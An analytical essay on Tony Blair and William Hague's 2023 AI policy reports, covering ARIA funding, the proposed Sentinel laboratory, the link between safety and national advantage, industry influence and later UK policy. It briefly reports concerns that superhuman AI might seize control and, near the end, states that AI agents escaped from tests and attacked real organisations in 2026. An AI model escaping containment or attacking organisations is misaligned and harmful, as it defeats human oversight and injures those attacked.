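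Later events support Blair and Hague's argument for closure better than the evidence they gave at the time. Reviewers demanded better management in 2024 and were still demanding it in 2026, by which time the Turing had lost a chief executive and a chair. Replacing the institute with a new laboratory would have avoided the struggle to reform it, but would also have meant dropping health and environmental projects that the reviewers thought worthwhile.

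### The budget for ARIA

Blair and Hague also called ARIA's budget "far too low". They wanted a minimum of £2 billion a year throughout the next Parliament, or £10 billion over five years. The annual figure was about a tenth of what they estimated Britain spent on research.

Even if spread over only four years, ARIA's initial £800 million comes to £200 million a year, a tenth of the recommended amount. Labour's 2025 Spending Review promised roughly £1 billion for the four years to 2030, which raises the annual average to about £250 million, still far below the recommended amount.

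They had some reason to hold back. ARIA had not launched a research programme by June 2023, so nobody knew yet whether it worked, and Blair and Hague themselves expected it to underspend in its early years. Its programme on the mathematical safety of AI systems costs £59 million. At that size, £2 billion a year would pay for about 34 new programmes annually, each needing a manager able to choose good risky projects. DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, had a budget of about $4 billion in 2023, in an economy eight times as large. Relative to the economy, Blair and Hague were asking for an agency about five times the size of DARPA.

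## How the reports joined safety to national advantage

Blair and Hague could have made two separate cases, one for spending more on AI and another for controlling it. Instead they argued that each would help the other, so the same laboratories, computers and staff could make Britain richer and AI safer. They never set the argument out in one place, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies compete with one another, which means, as Blair and Hague wrote in June, that "safety is not the priority".
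2. The state has to step in, but it cannot regulate what it "neither understands nor can predict".
3. To understand the most advanced AI, the state needs its own researchers near the frontier, who can "speak on the same terms as OpenAI and DeepMind".
4. Those researchers, and a reputation for safe AI, would put Britain in "a unique position to attract talent and capital".
5. National capability therefore makes AI safer, and safer AI makes the country stronger.

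The first step is plausible but too sweeping. Competition encourages some kinds of safety, because a company whose model makes obvious mistakes loses customers, but it gives firms less reason to spend money preventing rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people. The second step is hard to fault, because the government had little expertise on frontier AI in mid-2023.

The third claim is true only in a weaker form than Blair and Hague needed. The AI Security Institute has tested leading models without training any of its own to match them. Its record supports a well-staffed testing body, but not 30,000 chips or an exascale computer, which need some other justification, such as their value to science.

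On the fourth step, Blair and Hague wanted Britain to lead in safe AI as it had led in medicine. The comparison is less encouraging than they intended. In February they had warned that every phase of British clinical research was in marked decline and that the country was losing its share of world investment in the life sciences. A good reputation had evidently not kept the work in Britain. A medicines regulator also controls the approval that companies need to sell their products, while Sentinel, the proposed national laboratory, would at first have had only its reputation to offer.

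### From February to June

Most of these ideas appear in the February report, but Blair and Hague had not yet connected them. They justified a state-built AI system on grounds of national security and economic competitiveness. Safety came much later in the report, among proposals for international partnerships, and they wrote more about hostile governments than about dangerous AI. They described China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and cited a parliamentary committee's finding that China had made 90 per cent of the proposals for surveillance-technology standards at a United Nations agency between 2016 and 2019.

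Blair and Hague wanted an informal "T3" group in which Britain, the United States and the EU would agree common positions on technology standards. They also wanted export controls to keep AI away from authoritarian countries. They spent a few paragraphs warning about AI itself, and suggested better benchmarks and some monitoring of the computers that companies used for training. They wanted to act partly because they thought Britain had an "absolute advantage over all other countries except the US and possibly China".

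The June report gave safety its own chapter. Blair and Hague now warned that AI systems smarter than humans might try to seize control, and they changed the purpose of the public laboratory from owning AI to controlling it. They compared the scientists they hoped to recruit with the mathematicians and physicists who worked on security problems in the 1940s.

The public alarm of that spring probably explains only some of the change. According to *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, the team began thinking about a paper on AI as soon as the first report was out, before most of the famous warnings. One of the four authors had been worried for longer. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team in Downing Street often spoke to researchers at AI companies. The researchers thought superintelligence was much closer than public discussion suggested, and some were frightened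 because they did not know how to control what they were making.

### Where the aims conflict

Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to stay close to the leading companies but to make AI more capable only if doing so also made it safer. They set no such limit on the June report's other proposals, which included £2 billion a year for ARIA, a tenfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, and new "Disruptive Innovation Laboratories" that would combine AI with 15 other disciplines. They complained that Britain was "showing signs of slowing in terms of AI progress", but also suggested that Sentinel might help coordinate a slowdown.

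Safety and national advantage are compatible aims as long as Britain is behind, because a country loses little by agreeing to a limit that only its rivals have reached. If the programme had worked and Britain had caught up, ministers would have had to choose between the two aims, and Blair and Hague did not say how they should choose.

The reports' approach to regulation had a similar tension. They promised rules that would go well beyond existing proposals and still suit companies better than the EU's, but they also called for "a relatively less regulated AI ecosystem". These aims are best reconciled if the rules depended on size, with strict ones for a few very large developers and light ones for start-ups. Several proposals fit this reading, including the duty to report training runs as large as GPT-4's. But the strictest rules would then have applied to the companies Britain had most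 reason to please, because they had the most jobs and investment to offer.

The wording of the recommendations suggests that national advantage came before safety. Blair and Hague gave figures and deadlines when they asked for money or machines, but their proposals to limit the leading companies were tentative or conditional. Companies "could" have to hand their code to Sentinel if enough countries agreed, and governments should discuss which abilities "may possibly need to be banned". Some of this caution reflected uncertainty, because nobody in 2023 knew what a good safety rule for a frontier model would look like. But Blair and Hague were also uncertain how much computing power Britain would need, and they still asked for a specific number of chips, 30,000.

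The main exception is deepfakes. Blair and Hague called unequivocally for fines and a ban, but these measures would have placed very little burden on the developers of the most advanced models.

British leadership was also in tension with the proposal for an international regulator. In June Blair and Hague wanted every country, including China, to agree on some basic principles, but they wanted to invite only "allied countries" into Sentinel. The laboratory was meant to become the "brain" of the future global regulator, yet it would have belonged to one side of the rivalry that made global regulation difficult.

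A later British project combined safety and national advantage more successfully. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how 100 experts wrote the international scientific report on AI safety, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, including the United States and China. Britain gained influence by doing the administrative work and having Yoshua Bengio chair the report. This arrangement was easier for a report with no binding force than it would have been for a regulator.

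### The race, and the cost of entering it

Blair and Hague argued that competition makes companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind careless about safety. It should affect governments the same way, but they did not apply the argument to Britain. In February, in a passage about speeding up Whitehall, they wrote that "in a tech race going slow may be worse than failing fast". That may be good advice for buying software, but a safety researcher would give the opposite advice about a dangerous model.

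Others were already making this objection. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a Chatham House paper from April 2023, Holland Michel listed the idea of a race among states as one of four assumptions that policymakers had hardly questioned. CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) summarised a briefing paper warning British policymakers that "arms-racing dynamics" tempt those involved to take bigger risks to stay ahead. A government that builds up its own AI for fear of dependence also gives its neighbours a reason to do the same.

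The fullest criticism of the race argument comes from an early 2024 essay by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. The essay calls the arms race the "founding myth" of British AI policy and cites the June report as an example of the recent talk about sovereign capability. It argues that ministers who think they are in a race ask only how fast AI is advancing, never what kind of AI the country needs. It says they also gain little independence, a result it calls a "fantasy of independence", because British AI runs on American money and infrastructure.

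Ian Hogarth was concerned with both national advantage and safety. In 2018 he predicted an AI arms race between countries and asked whether Britain should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind, or should even buy it back. In 2023, shortly before he took over the taskforce, he called for the race to slow down.

Blair and Hague had a reasonable reply to the charge that Britain would speed up AI worldwide. The United States and China would compete whatever Britain did, and Britain's spending was too small to change their plans. Blair and Hague also wanted talks with China, which people trying to win an arms race don't usually propose. And a body that only tests models adds nothing to the race. But this reply does not address the concern that talk of a race may make British ministers hesitate to regulate companies they hope will help the country keep up.

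But if Britain was too small to affect the race, it was probably also too small to lead it. In its essay, the AI Now Institute cites figures showing that Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 per cent to 1.9 per cent without DeepMind. One American-owned company therefore accounted for almost three-quarters of the British share. The institute also doubts that the British market is large enough to influence how companies develop AI, through either investment or regulation.

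This is a strong objection to building frontier models, and Blair and Hague partly accepted it when they dropped the state-built system. It is a much weaker objection to testing, which has turned out to be affordable. The essay's alternative is for Britain to use the assets it has, such as health-service data, to encourage AI that protects privacy, respects environmental limits and helps to discover drugs. That could be worthwhile, but people using foreign models would still attack British hospitals and power stations, and the government would still need to know what those models could do.

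### Advice from industry

Blair and Hague wanted to bring executives into government, perhaps putting the head of a company's laboratory in charge of Sentinel, and to seek "meaningful input from leading global tech companies". A critic could fairly object that they were asking for safety advice from the same companies they had observed putting safety second.

The reports' acknowledgements list 18 people, seven of whom worked for companies: three for DeepMind, two for Faculty, one for Graphcore and one for the defence company Helsing. An eighth, Nathan Benaich, invests in AI start-ups. Some of the recommendations would have helped these firms. Faculty sells AI to the public sector, where Blair and Hague wanted much more of it. Graphcore designed chips, and Blair and Hague wanted to use supercomputer purchases to support British industry. Larry Ellison, a donor to the Tony Blair Institute,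 co-founded Oracle, which rents out computing power, and the June report recommended that the government rent more of it. These overlapping interests are a reason to read the recommendations carefully, but they do not show that anyone asked for those recommendations.

Other recommendations went against the same companies' interests, so any capture was incomplete. DeepMind would have faced Sentinel's tests and a duty to report its largest training runs, and Helsing might have faced international rules on autonomous weapons. The acknowledgements also include three people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that often criticises the industry. One of them, Elliot Jones, later commented on a draft of the AI Now Institute's essay.

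Blair and Hague's best reply is that the companies had the expertise, so the government had to get it from them or go without. They saw Sentinel as the eventual way to end this dependence, because it would give ministers "non-conflicting expertise". That is a good answer if the public body can act against the companies' wishes. The AI Now Institute feared that the AI Safety Institute could not, and might become "the provider of voluntary services to large incumbent companies". The AI Safety Institute's staff have since published many findings unfavourable to companies, but it still has no power to demand a model, so the concern remains.

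### Harms that had already begun

A month before the June report, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that warnings about superintelligence were science fiction "dressed up as science". They wanted politicians to deal with the damage AI was already doing. Part of the concern is that a minister with one AI bill and one budget may devote both to preventing a catastrophe that might never happen, while people lose benefits or job interviews because of biased software.

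Blair and Hague acknowledged such harms. They listed biased hiring, facial recognition, the treatment of workers who prepare training data, and the concentration of market power, for which they cited the AI Now Institute. But they paid less attention to these risks when they wrote about public services. They wanted AI to estimate the probability that a person was eligible for a benefit, and officials to review the unusual cases. When Smith asked Blair about bias in such systems, Blair said "you've got to go with this because of the enormous benefits" and investigate the problem areas afterwards. He was therefore less cautious about bias, which had already occurred, than about a harm that was still hypothetical.

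The best defence of the emphasis on extreme risks is that other bodies already dealt with discrimination and data protection, while almost nobody in government in early 2023 was examining frontier models. A UK government paper with five scenarios for AI in 2030 found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though it noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The events of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real organisations, have made it harder to dismiss such risks as "science fiction".

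The older harms have not become any smaller, though, and Mittelstadt and Wachter were right to worry about where attention would go, because most of the money went to the newer harms. By the Tony Blair Institute's own figures, the government had by September 2024 set aside £400 million for the AI Safety Institute until the end of the decade, and £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI.

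### How the emphasis moved after 2023

Those figures appear in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper that the Tony Blair Institute wrote after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. The institute gave qualified support to Labour's planned law on frontier AI. It approved of making companies' voluntary safety promises binding and giving the AI Safety Institute legal independence. But it told ministers not to rush, and argued that the models then available posed too little danger to justify restrictive rules.

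The paper also reversed a central idea of the June report. Blair and Hague had wanted Sentinel to become an international regulator within five years. The Tony Blair Institute now argued that the AI Safety Institute should not become a regulator, because that would damage its standing as a trusted technical body and its relationship with industry. There is a sensible case for separating research from enforcement. The concern about industry is more troubling, because a public body that avoids powers to stay on good terms with companies has already given up some of its independence.

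The think tank then wrote more about using AI than about controlling it. In February 2025 Blair and Hague published another joint report, on AI in scientific research. They called AI in research "an economic and strategic imperative" and made proposals on visas, research funding and training, according to Times Higher Education's *Blair calls for UK to create new ‘global talent AI visa’* (2025). Later that year the think tank polled more than 3,700 adults and found that 38 per cent saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20 per cent as an opportunity. Computing reported that the think tank considered lack of trust the greatest barrier to adoption and urged the government to overcome it.

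The Tony Blair Institute's view of open models also changed. In June 2023 Blair and Hague wanted controlled access even to a small public language model. The institute's *Open source AI critical for middle powers global standing* urges countries like Britain and Japan to make open-source AI a national priority, so that they can stay globally competitive without building frontier models. This is cheaper than building them and reduces dependence on any one supplier, but it gives up much of the control that had seemed important in 2023.

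Safety remained part of this work, but its purpose changed. In 2023 Blair and Hague argued that safety research would bring talent and investment to Britain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate*, a list of its publications, later described checking AI systems as vital for safe use and as a way to increase trust and economic growth. The main benefit was now that people who trusted AI would use more of it. This goal is easier to achieve because products only have to work well enough to satisfy customers and the public, but it offers less protection against dangers that neither group can see.

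British policy moved in the same direction, and for a while moved faster. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, concluded that governments had gone to Paris in February 2025 to show their commitment to accelerating AI, and that they seemed to have less appetite for significant regulation than before. Days after the summit, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that Labour had not yet kept its promise to regulate the most advanced developers. It proposed a flexible regulator for them, along with updated discrimination and copyright laws, to address both extreme risks and everyday harms.

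The government and the think tank moved apart in 2026. In September Blair told politicians to adapt to AI or suffer "profound and compounding disadvantage" (Harding, 2026, *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*). A month later ministers were promising new safeguards. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, quoted a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power", which would have fitted Blair and Hague's position in June 2023. By the end of November Andy Burnham was calling for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI.

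A guest commentary for RUSI has since taken the link between sovereignty and safety much further, arguing that true AI sovereignty means keeping humanity in control and that Britain should therefore lead an effort to prohibit superintelligence. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, took a recent warning by Anthropic seriously but did not want it used as a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

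In December, Krasodomski (2026) discussed Burnham's plans in *How the UK should push for safer AI* and thought Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global limits on AI, but only if the United States and China supported them. Britain's testing gives it evidence to bring to those talks, but no way to make either country accept a limit, and more British computing power would not change that.
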